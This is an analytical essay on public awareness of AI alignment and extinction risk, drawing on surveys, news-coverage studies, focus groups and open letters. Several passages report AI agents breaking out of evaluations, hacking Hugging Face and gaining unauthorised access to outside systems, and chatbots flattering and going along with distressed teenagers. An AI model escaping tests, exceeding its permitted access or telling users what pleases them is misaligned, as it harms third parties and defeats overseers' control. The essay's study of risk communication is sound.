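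skluug is right about the plot, but the films do not show training giving a system a goal that its developers never chose. Instead, Skynet becomes dangerous when it "becomes self aware". A viewer could learn from this that an AI might resist being switched off, and also, wrongly, that it would first have to wake up. Many viewers may not learn even the first lesson. Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, by a fan who has seen the first two films dozens of times, concedes that most people remember a time-travelling android who gets into fights.

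Films about AI have reached a large audience, but most people evidently didn't treat them as forecasts. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Six years later, only 7% of the Existential Risk Observatory's American participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction, even though "robots" counted as a correct answer.

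Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young also tested whether science fiction affects political opinions. They asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which films and series they had seen. Half were asked about the films first. They report in Good Authority that reminding people of the films had no significant effect overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition. This could mean that the films influenced them, or that people who already worry about technology watch more films about it.

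Fiction may become more useful once something similar has happened in reality. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans used dials to record their reactions as they listened to messages. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that after hearing how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have prompted some of these references. Participants used these stories to make sense of a real event, and many were horrified by what had happened.

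### Start with extinction or with jobs?

The jobs theme did best in the message test, but it is not about misalignment. A campaign about jobs could persuade translators to write to Congress without teaching them that an AI system might pursue a goal nobody gave it.

A message about children can come closer to explaining alignment. In focus groups, people repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had died by suicide after confiding in chatbots. No developer wants a chatbot to encourage a desperate child, but a chatbot trained to please its users may go along with what they say. The UN panel counts this kind of agreement and flattery as an alignment failure, so a campaigner could use such a case to explain how training produces behaviour that nobody wanted. If the campaigner only asks for age limits, though, parents will learn little more than that chatbots are bad for children.

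The case for starting with familiar harms is that people already care about them. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) finds that voters see AI and the cost of living as one threat from a system rigged for the elite, and that 79% worry that the government has no plan for the displacement of whole industries. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that pressure over such harms could produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. But they warn that governments could stop at parental controls, which would satisfy the public and do nothing about a misaligned agent.

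The focus groups give some support to this approach. Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moving on to the Hugging Face incident, and only then raising catastrophe. The first-round script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which did not convince conservatives. The second-round script replaced these warnings with the incident, and participants found the future dangers much more plausible. Other parts of the script also changed, and focus groups are small, so the incident may not fully explain the difference.

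Participants in the first round supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner whose only goal is to get these policies adopted may therefore not need to mention catastrophe.

The best argument for plain talk of extinction is honesty. skluug thinks that advocates who believe AI could kill everyone should say so, even if it sounds crazy, because listeners will otherwise wonder what they are hiding. There is also some evidence that plain talk works in practice. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading five headlines made people take existential harm more seriously, and more than a hundred British parliamentarians have signed a statement that mentions extinction. The New York canvasser used phrases such as "the labs developing it don't even know how it works" and had full conversations with about 90% of the voters who responded. But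 these were mostly people who had stopped to read a flyer, and the canvasser avoided telling them that everyone would die soon, for fear of demotivating them.

I think the canvasser's approach is the most promising of these for raising awareness, because it describes the mechanism without making the listener contemplate the end of the world. Researchers could easily test it against the alternatives. They could give one group a message about jobs, another a message about extinction, and a third a plain account of how AI systems learn unintended goals, then ask everyone a month later what could go wrong with AI and why.

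An alliance built on jobs may also break up when it has to choose a policy. The canvasser expects that halting AI development now would cause a recession. If so, people who joined to protect their jobs would have good reason to oppose a halt, which is what those most afraid of extinction want.

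## Has news coverage hidden the risk or revealed it?

In the year before ChatGPT launched, leading American newspapers barely mentioned the idea that AI could destroy humanity. Between 2022 and 2024, existential risk came up in about 7% of a large international sample of articles on AI's harms, so it received some coverage without crowding out other harms. Existential risk became a major story in the summer of 2026. More people now name AI unprompted as an extinction risk, but the evidence that coverage caused the rise is circumstantial.

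### How coverage can affect awareness

News coverage influences which subjects people think about, an effect researchers call agenda-setting. Someone who has read twenty articles about AI and jobs, and none about loss of control, is unlikely to write "AI" when a survey asks what could cause human extinction.

Coverage also depends on whom journalists quote. A reporter who speaks only to the maker of a medical chatbot will mostly hear about faster diagnoses, while a former employee might describe the tests that the company skipped. An article can also mention extinction without explaining how it might happen.

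*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) points out that the effect of a news story depends on a reader's education, values and experience of the subject. Companies and officials also influence what journalists write. If the public worries about the same things that newspapers warn about, the newspapers may not be the cause.

### Before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues had three graduate students code 208 articles about AI that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Few used the terms "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence", and those that did tended to criticise them as hype.

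Journalists mostly wrote about existing products, and 90% of the articles focused on the present. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, so journalists were not passing over extinction in favour of other dramatic predictions. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI had technical shortcomings. The argument for alignment risk starts from the claim that someone will soon build very capable AI, and readers who trusted this coverage had good reason to doubt that claim.

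About 75% of the articles (155) cited somebody from a company. Former employees appeared in 32 and activists in eight. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of the 41 that quoted nobody with such a stake. The choice of story may explain part of this gap, because a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company.

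Overall, 46% of the articles emphasised benefits and 37% emphasised costs, but nearly half the articles came from *The Wall Street Journal*, the most positive of the three newspapers. If each newspaper counted equally, the figures would be about 42% and 40%.

Other research on the period is also mixed. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* acknowledges "plenty of sensationalist coverage focused on killer robots", but concludes from existing research that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and journalists often take their claims at face value. A study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023 found more criticism than researchers had assumed. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the newspapers also tended to present AI's advance as inevitable. Such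 coverage could lead readers to worry about AI without showing them that anyone might be able to change its course.

### How much coverage was about extinction?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the largest count, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that described harmful effects of AI and sort those effects into categories. They checked the categories against a sample coded by people. The existential category covered human extinction, loss of control and misalignment.

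It appeared in 7.24% of the articles that described harm, or about 1,180 articles. The share is much lower if the comparison includes all the articles about AI:

| Articles compared | Number | Share mentioning existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Those describing a harmful effect of AI | 16,312 | 7.2% |
| Those describing any effect of AI | 32,439 | 3.6% |
| All AI articles | 42,853 | 2.8% |

Critics could quote 2.8% as evidence that the media neglected the risk or 7.2% as evidence that the media dwelt on it, though both figures come from the same 1,180 articles. Neither figure measures the share of articles that explained alignment risk. Some articles probably warned of humanity's demise in a sentence without explaining how training could give a system an unintended goal.

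The choice of category makes even more difference. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study by the same three researchers, covered six countries over the same period but used a different list of risks. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20.0% of the American articles that described harm. That category includes both AI escaping human control and chatbots whose safeguards are easy to bypass. Left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about unreliable chatbots, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm and extinction.

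The 27-country study found a similar political difference. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles about AI harms in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones. But in 2023 Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to think AI could threaten humanity, and in September 2026 Trump voters were less likely than Harris voters to see a serious risk. If coverage strongly determined what people believe, we might expect Republicans to be more worried than Democrats.

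The researchers could retrieve only 26% of the articles they sought for the first study and 17.5% for the second, partly because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are probably under-represented in both. The 7.2% figure is also only a rough estimate, because in some of the categories that Allaham and colleagues kept, more than a third of GPT-4o's labels disagreed with those of the human coders.

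Whether 7% counts as neglect depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is. Carlsmith, who thought the chance was above 10%, could reasonably want more coverage than Thorstad would. The case for neglect is stronger for 2021 and 2022, when a regular reader of three leading newspapers could easily have missed the subject.

### Did extinction stories crowd out other harms?

The opposite complaint is that journalists have been too eager to write about doom. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* compares AI coverage to the earlier backlash against social media companies and calls the panic about AI far more extreme. One journalist interviewed for the article said that people do not see most transformative technologies as an existential risk.

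In the 27-country sample, 25.3% of the harm articles discussed economic risks, 13.6% privacy and 13.0% discrimination. Each subject appeared more often than existential risk, so the counts do not support the claim that extinction dominated coverage up to late 2024. Environmental harm, at 1.9%, was the only one of the study's six main categories to appear less often than existential risk. Environmental advocates therefore have some reason to complain about the balance, but societal risks such as job loss and disinformation received far more coverage than extinction.

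These figures combine nearly three years of articles, so they cannot show whether coverage of one subject grew at another's expense. Booth (2026) reports in *TIME* that AI incidents in a database of media reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. By October, the 2025 total had already passed the total for 2024. Journalists evidently kept reporting present harms after the extinction warnings of 2023. But the increase may partly reflect wider use of AI, and it does not show whether present harms kept their share of the coverage.

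An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, examines shares of coverage directly. It sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share, some a shrinking share, and others intermittent attention. But a theme's share can shrink for many reasons. If reports of cyberattacks double while reports about privacy stay level, privacy's share falls even with no reports about extinction.

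A lot of AI news also concerns neither kind of danger. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) coded 498 articles about AI in Danish companies by hand and found that 47% were positive and 32% neutral. The sample consists of business stories, so it shows little about how Danish journalists treat alignment risk. But a Dane who follows AI mainly through such stories will mostly read about companies using it.

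Coverage also concentrates on a few companies and people. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-measurement firm Carma, found that in a sample of 12,000 articles from 2025, OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies, while Anthropic, which presents itself as the more cautious company, received 4%. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI received 33% of the coverage and Dario Amodei of Anthropic received 4%. Carma's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) analysed another 6,006 articles, but these run only to June 2026, and no published content analysis seems to cover the months that followed, when the warnings became much more prominent.

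### The summer of 2026

The main events followed each other within eight weeks:

- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had hacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that the company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".
- 28 July: Employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Amodei.
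- 30 July: Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests.
- 4 August: The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a short account of it.
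- 8 September: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly.
- 9 September: Anthropic published an assessment that added a fourth incident, and said that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, would investigate.
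- 12 September: Amodei called for a slowdown and warned that rogue AI agents, acting in swarms, might be only six months away from taking control of the internet, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Altman also called for a slowdown, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

Politico's survey started the day after Amodei's call, Reuters/Ipsos finished theirs on 20 September, and Quinnipiac published its results on 30 September. These polls measure what people thought after the warnings, but most of their questions about catastrophe have no comparable figure from before July.

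Some reporting suggested a change that the polls had not measured. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) based its headline on a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity and 22% saw a very small risk or none. A person can call a risk moderate without being terrified, and the article gives no earlier result to justify the word "now".

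In 2021 and 2022, articles that quoted companies tended to be favourable to AI, so heavy reliance on industry sources would have hidden the risk. In 2026, the companies themselves disclosed most of the incidents and their leaders called for a slowdown, so a reporter who quoted only industry sources could still have written an alarming article.

### Why one resignation spread

Coxon's warning reached far more people than similar ones had. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares three resignation posts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days.

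One user can view a post several times, and viewing it doesn't imply agreement. Lichtenberg overlooks this when he writes that over 100 million accounts on X are showing that the public is ready for the subject. Even so, the differences in view counts are too large to dismiss. The content alone probably doesn't explain them, since he describes Leike's post as nearly identical to Coxon's.

One explanation is that people were already angry about AI for other reasons. Opposition to data centres was widespread by the summer, so people were receptive to warnings about the industry. There was no such backlash when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Coxon also had immediate support from people inside Anthropic, including the head of its alignment science team, and he posted only weeks after the public had learned of the incidents.

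Another possibility is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones. Small accidents, such as which popular account shares a post first, can decide which of two similar warnings spreads. A cascade could also raise unprompted awareness without improving understanding. Someone who has repeatedly seen "AI could kill us all" will probably remember it when a pollster asks about extinction, but may not know how it could happen.

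Members of Congress reacted quickly. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Semafor report that three senators were negotiating a safety bill "motivated largely" by Coxon's resignation. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack. The claim about the bill comes from unnamed people who knew of the talks, and politicians may have had other reasons to act two months before an election. But the claim links a particular warning to a nameable response, which none of the evidence about the general public does.

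### What does the timing prove?

The Existential Risk Observatory found that unprompted awareness rose from 24% in December 2025 to 34% in its latest survey. It suspects that faster AI progress, the "rogue AI summer" and the media attention that summer attracted may have caused the rise. It presents this explanation as a personal impression, and the dates leave considerable doubt about it.

The Observatory did not survey anyone between the two dates, so some of the 10-point rise may have happened before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Nine more months of growth at the earlier rate would have added about 4 points even without the summer's incidents. The incidents could have caused the other 6, but with samples of 300, those points could also be partly chance.

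The experience of 2023 is also a reason for caution, because it shows that prominent warnings do not guarantee a large rise in awareness. Hinton's resignation and the statement on extinction signed by scientists and company heads both came in May of that year. Unprompted awareness was 12% the month before and only 15% a year later. The samples were small, so the true rise could have been as much as 8 points, and the warnings may have had some effect.

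Quinnipiac asked Americans a broader question before and after the events listed above. In March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, 53% did, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. If the September poll had about the same margin of error as the March one (3.3 points), the true share is unlikely to have risen by more than about 3 points.

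This is good evidence that the summer did not turn many more people against AI in general, but much weaker evidence that people learned nothing about the danger of extinction. A woman who uses AI to plan meals might read about the Hugging Face incident, decide that AI could one day escape human control, and still expect it to be useful in her daily life. Her neighbour, who already expected AI to do more harm than good because of his job, might learn the same thing without changing his answer either.

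### Personal use, job fears and faster progress

The larger change in Quinnipiac's polls came before the summer:

| Share of Americans | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| Expect AI to reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Say they have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |

The incidents disclosed from July onwards cannot have caused any of these changes. Gallup (2026) also found growing pessimism over a similar period. The share of respondents who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level (40%).

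Job fears fit the rise in general pessimism well, since both grew by more than ten points in less than a year. They explain unprompted awareness of extinction risk less convincingly, because losing a job to AI is not a reason to expect human extinction. They could still contribute indirectly, since people who fear for their jobs may read more about AI and come across warnings they would otherwise have missed.

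Personal use could make the first step of the argument easier to believe, because people see for themselves what AI can do. But use did not keep rising in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of respondents who had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July, while the share who had not used it at all rose from 16% to 21%. So greater use can't easily explain a rise in awareness over those months, though people may have drawn conclusions from earlier use.

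Heavy users of AI were also less gloomy. In the second survey, 29% of them expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike AI may avoid it. Either way, the gap does not suggest that using AI makes people expect disaster.

The second Annenberg survey ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so it records opinion just before the incidents became news. In that survey, 76% of respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 78% in the first, which shows no sign of growing exposure. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the surveys, while expectations about AI's overall effect hardly changed. People can evidently change their minds quickly about one aspect of AI without changing their general opinion of it. Unprompted awareness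 of extinction risk might also have grown without changing that general opinion.

Among the other possible causes of growing awareness, faster AI progress is the hardest to separate from news coverage. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8% said it was developing more slowly. Capable agents made the summer's incidents possible, but hardly anyone outside the companies and organisations involved saw them happen, so most people could learn of them only from the news or from someone who had followed it. Coverage therefore probably contributed to growing awareness, even if the incidents themselves mattered more than how journalists covered them.

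A daily survey with an open-ended question about extinction could have separated some of these causes. Job fears and personal use were unlikely to change much between 7 and 11 September, so a jump in awareness over those days would have suggested an effect from Coxon's resignation and its coverage. But Anthropic's assessment of 9 September fell in the same period, which would have made the effects harder to separate. Researchers could reduce that problem by asking people which stories they had seen and by interviewing the same people before and after the next major warning.

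## Have low status and distrust of the messengers kept people away?

Low status probably discouraged some AI researchers from studying or discussing alignment risk, especially before 2023, but the evidence is mostly personal testimony. Researchers were about right about their colleagues' views on AGI in the one survey that seems to have tested this. Distrust of AI companies is very common, but most Americans who distrust the companies' leaders are still concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

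### How silence can sustain itself

Suppose six of ten AI researchers who work together privately worry that people could lose control of advanced AI. Each of the six assumes the others find the idea silly, so nobody mentions it. After a year of this silence, all six are more certain that they are alone, and a new student concludes that serious people don't discuss the subject.

Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. People wrongly believe that most of their group disagrees with them, so they go along with a majority that doesn't exist. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a study of AI agents that also reviews the research on people, cites a 1993 study in which Prentice and Miller found that college students overestimated how comfortable their peers were with alcohol. This misperception kept a drinking culture going even though many students were privately uncomfortable with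 it. Later researchers found similar patterns in views on climate policy and gender norms.

Pluralistic ignorance can last for years and then end quickly. In some experiments, people changed their behaviour soon after researchers told them what their peers really thought. So if pluralistic ignorance has held back discussion of alignment risk, we would expect AI researchers to speak more freely once they learn how many colleagues share their concern.

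### Do AI researchers hide their concern?

To show that pluralistic ignorance exists among AI researchers, someone would need evidence that:

1. Many of them privately take the risk seriously.
2. They underestimate how many of their colleagues do.
3. They keep quiet for that reason.
4. They speak up more once they learn the truth.

About half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from loss of control, which is good evidence for the first point.

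*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) tested the second by surveying 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with various statements, then predicted how many of their peers would agree. Fifty-eight percent agreed that understanding AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for the field. Their predictions were similar, so they knew the issue divided their colleagues.

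The same method revealed large misjudgements on other subjects. Respondents expected 47% of their peers to think scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem, but only 17% did. And 67% thought most research in their field had dubious scientific value, 19 points more than respondents had expected. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who hold this view may be less likely to say so in public. These researchers may therefore have shown pluralistic ignorance about the quality of their field, but apparently not about AGI.

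This is only moderate evidence against the theory. People with no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess around 50%, which looks accurate when the true figure is 58%. The respondents were only about 5% of those eligible, and 37% of them had heard about the survey through Twitter, where they may have followed the field's arguments closely. Calling AGI a priority is also much less embarrassing than saying it might kill everyone.

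Outsiders may have misjudged the field more than its members did. In *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a discussion of the results, one reader said they had expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or consider it catastrophic.

The evidence for the third point is mainly testimony. In *Facing ai extinction* (2023), a *New Scientist* article, an AI researcher recalls knowing the arguments before 2012 but assuming that colleagues "must have good reasons not to be worried". After ten years in the field, the researcher had concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical", and pointed to earlier cycles of hype that had come to nothing. In this account, low status led the researcher to treat colleagues' silence as evidence against the arguments, rather than to hide a belief in them.

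Career concerns may also have kept researchers away. Michael and colleagues point out that junior researchers may avoid a topic they think is important if they expect reviewers not to value it, but they offer this as a reason for running their survey, not as a finding. No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether fear for their careers has kept them quiet about extinction risk.

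Some people who are already convinced of the danger also hold back. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* complains that many of them are "far too cowardly in their communication", especially in policy work. The writer had urged the drafters of SB 1047, a failed California bill on AI safety reports, to be much more explicit about extinction. The writer reports that people respond well to bluntness, but bases this partly on reactions to a book, and people who liked it were probably more likely to get in touch.

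A simpler explanation for researchers' silence is that most of them worry more about other things. As Karanam emphasises, only 3% of the researchers in the University College London survey named existential risk as their top worry. They were answering a questionnaire rather than talking to colleagues, so stigma should have affected their answers less. Open contempt for the subject also seems to have become uncommon, since only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often wastes time.

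### From online forums to Nobel laureates

The idea of dangerous superintelligence had respectable beginnings. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. But in the 2000s, Yudkowsky, other writers and a few philosophers developed much of the detailed argument online rather than in AI laboratories. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia. This freed them from academia's problems, but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. They probably had less credibility as a result, since AI researchers had little reason to read work outside their usual journals and conferences.

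The topic's standing improved in 2014. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book setting out the argument. That year, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark also warned that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all", as Brookings recounts.

A year later, Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, reportedly compared worrying about existential risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison contains a real argument, that the problem is too distant to be worth working on yet. Answering the comparison takes much longer than repeating it, and it also makes anyone who works on the problem sound ridiculous.

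The biggest change came in May 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Critics could hardly say he did not understand the technology. Later that month, scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

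Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, called the statement a "coming-out", according to a news report carried by techyes. He said it was a common misconception, "even in the AI community", that there were only a handful of "doomers". That amounts to a claim of pluralistic ignorance, which the NLP survey from the year before does little to support. But the survey asked for opinions on AGI in general, while Hendrycks was talking about people who fear extinction.

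This higher standing did not last everywhere. International AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit in early 2025. Brookings welcomed the change because it considered other harms more urgent.

By October 2025, concern about superintelligence had spread from a few online forums to public figures with very different politics. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the statement's supporters included Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign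 an open letter on AI safety.

### What a public list of names can do

The organisers of both statements wanted to create common knowledge, and ControlAI is collecting parliamentarians' signatures for the same reason. In the preamble to its statement, the Center for AI Safety acknowledged that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

The ten researchers on the corridor show why a public list can help. Suppose each of the six worried researchers would speak up if they were sure that at least three others would too. If someone privately emails each of them to say that six people on the corridor are worried, they all learn this, but none of them knows whether the others got the email, so none can count on support. If the six names appear on a public website, everyone can see them and knows that everyone else can too. An organiser can also collect the names in private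 and publish them together, so nobody has to go first.

The names have to be genuine, and the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* explains that the Center for AI Safety checked them by email or personal contact. The signatories also have to agree on the text. Two months earlier, another open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Some experts had accepted the danger but rejected the pause, so Hendrycks left any remedy out of the statement.

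A list of names doesn't show how many people refused to sign or were never asked. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not sign. A reader who sees only the names might make the opposite mistake and conclude that nearly all experts agree. A year earlier, 64% of the NLP researchers who took a position had disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

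The signatories of the 2025 statement go further, wanting a ban on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The Future of Life Institute mentions several possible dangers, including economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and extinction, so people could sign for very different reasons. In a comment the institute published, Prince Harry wrote that AI "should serve humanity, not replace it", which someone could believe without having heard of misalignment.

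### Did the endorsements reach the public?

If prominent endorsements spread awareness, the number of people who name AI unprompted as an extinction risk should rise after each one. The Existential Risk Observatory's American surveys provide a rough test of this.

| Statement | Request | Some of the signatories | Awareness in the surveys before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A six-month pause | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak | 7%, then 12% |
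| May 2023 | Make extinction risk a global priority | Hinton, heads of AI companies | 12%, then 15% |
| October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it | Hinton, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon | 15%, then 24% |

The May 2023 statement provides the best test, because the surveys came one month before it and eleven months after. The 3-point rise between them could easily be chance.

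The other two increases are larger but are weaker evidence about endorsements. Millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time in early 2023, which alone could explain the first increase. The third was measured by two surveys about 20 months apart, and the October 2025 statement came out roughly 18 months into that period.

Endorsements may matter more to politicians, who need a respectable source to cite. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a web page that accompanies a 2025 book on the danger, collects remarks by American politicians. As long as thoughtful people "like Dr. Hinton" worried about the end of humanity, one said, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that." British parliamentarians likewise became more interested when ControlAI showed them who had signed the 2023 statement. However, the page selects quotations that show progress, and it names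 a lack of understanding, not low status, as the main obstacle.

The blogger thezvi supported the 2025 statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* because it was "very clearly" not yet common knowledge that building superintelligence under present conditions is unacceptable.

### Warning or sales pitch?

Many prominent warnings come from people who sell AI. Critics suspect them of marketing, since saying a product could end civilisation makes it sound very powerful. Critics also suspect them of seeking regulation that favours their own companies, since a rich company can afford safety tests and licences that might ruin a small competitor.

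In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, accepts that the risks may be real and that the people warning of them may be sincere. He argues that the warnings still work as marketing, because AI that could wipe out civilisation could surely also handle office work. This helps companies that need to justify enormous investments and are preparing to sell shares to the public.

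Serazio's own research partly contradicts the idea that fear sells AI to consumers. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If fear sold AI to consumers, we would expect companies to use some of it in their advertising. The warnings could still impress investors, who care more about how powerful the technology might become.

The regulation theory also fits only some of the facts. It could explain why a company would support expensive safety tests, but not why technology companies and investors spend so much on lobbying and on opposing politicians who favour regulation. The calls for a slowdown by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 are harder to interpret, because a slowdown would cost both companies money but could protect their lead.

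Most Americans do not seem to see the warnings as marketing. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that the sceptics are a "loud minority" and that the public largely believes the industry's leaders. The second conclusion goes too far, because some of the other respondents may have had no opinion or suspected another motive.

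Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll found later that month that 45% had no trust at all in them, 29% answered "not so much", and 24% had some or a lot.

But distrust did not prevent concern. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, at least 47% of Americans (73 + 74 − 100) were both concerned and distrustful, or nearly two thirds of those who distrusted the leaders. Distrust may even increase concern, because a dangerous technology is more frightening in the hands of people you think are dishonest. Quinnipiac also found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. People might well want this if they believed the danger was real but didn't trust the companies to deal with it.

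Distrust can still weaken a particular message, and it may explain why warnings from company heads failed to convince conservatives in the Engagious focus groups.

### People with less to sell

The usual reply to the claim that these warnings are marketing is that people with nothing to sell give them too. Hawking and Bostrom published theirs in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left his job at Google to speak more freely.

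Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt". Both Anthropic and OpenAI had already lost prominent employees over safety concerns. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Coxon was leaving the industry altogether. He called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, though not fake, and said that researchers carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

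Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". It is hard to see how a company gains customers by admitting that it doesn't know how to make the next version of its product safe, even if it might boast that the product is powerful.

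These witnesses are not fully independent, because many of them have read the same essays and worked with the same people. Former employees may also still own shares. Sincere people can be wrong, so even proof of the witnesses' good faith would not show whether they are right about alignment risk.

Sceptics can have ties to AI companies too. Brookings, which called existential risk less urgent than other AI problems, discloses that Meta is one of its donors and says that donations do not influence its findings. To be consistent, readers who dismiss every warning from someone with links to an AI company should be equally suspicious of Brookings's view. It makes more sense to judge the warnings and the sceptics' views on their arguments.

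### Effective altruists, doomers and accelerationists

The reputation of alignment risk is also tied to that of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of doing good. Many of them concluded that reducing the risk of extinction was one of the best, and donors linked to the movement paid for much of the early research on alignment. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's most prominent donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The scandal gave people who knew of alignment risk mainly through effective altruism a reason to be wary of the idea.

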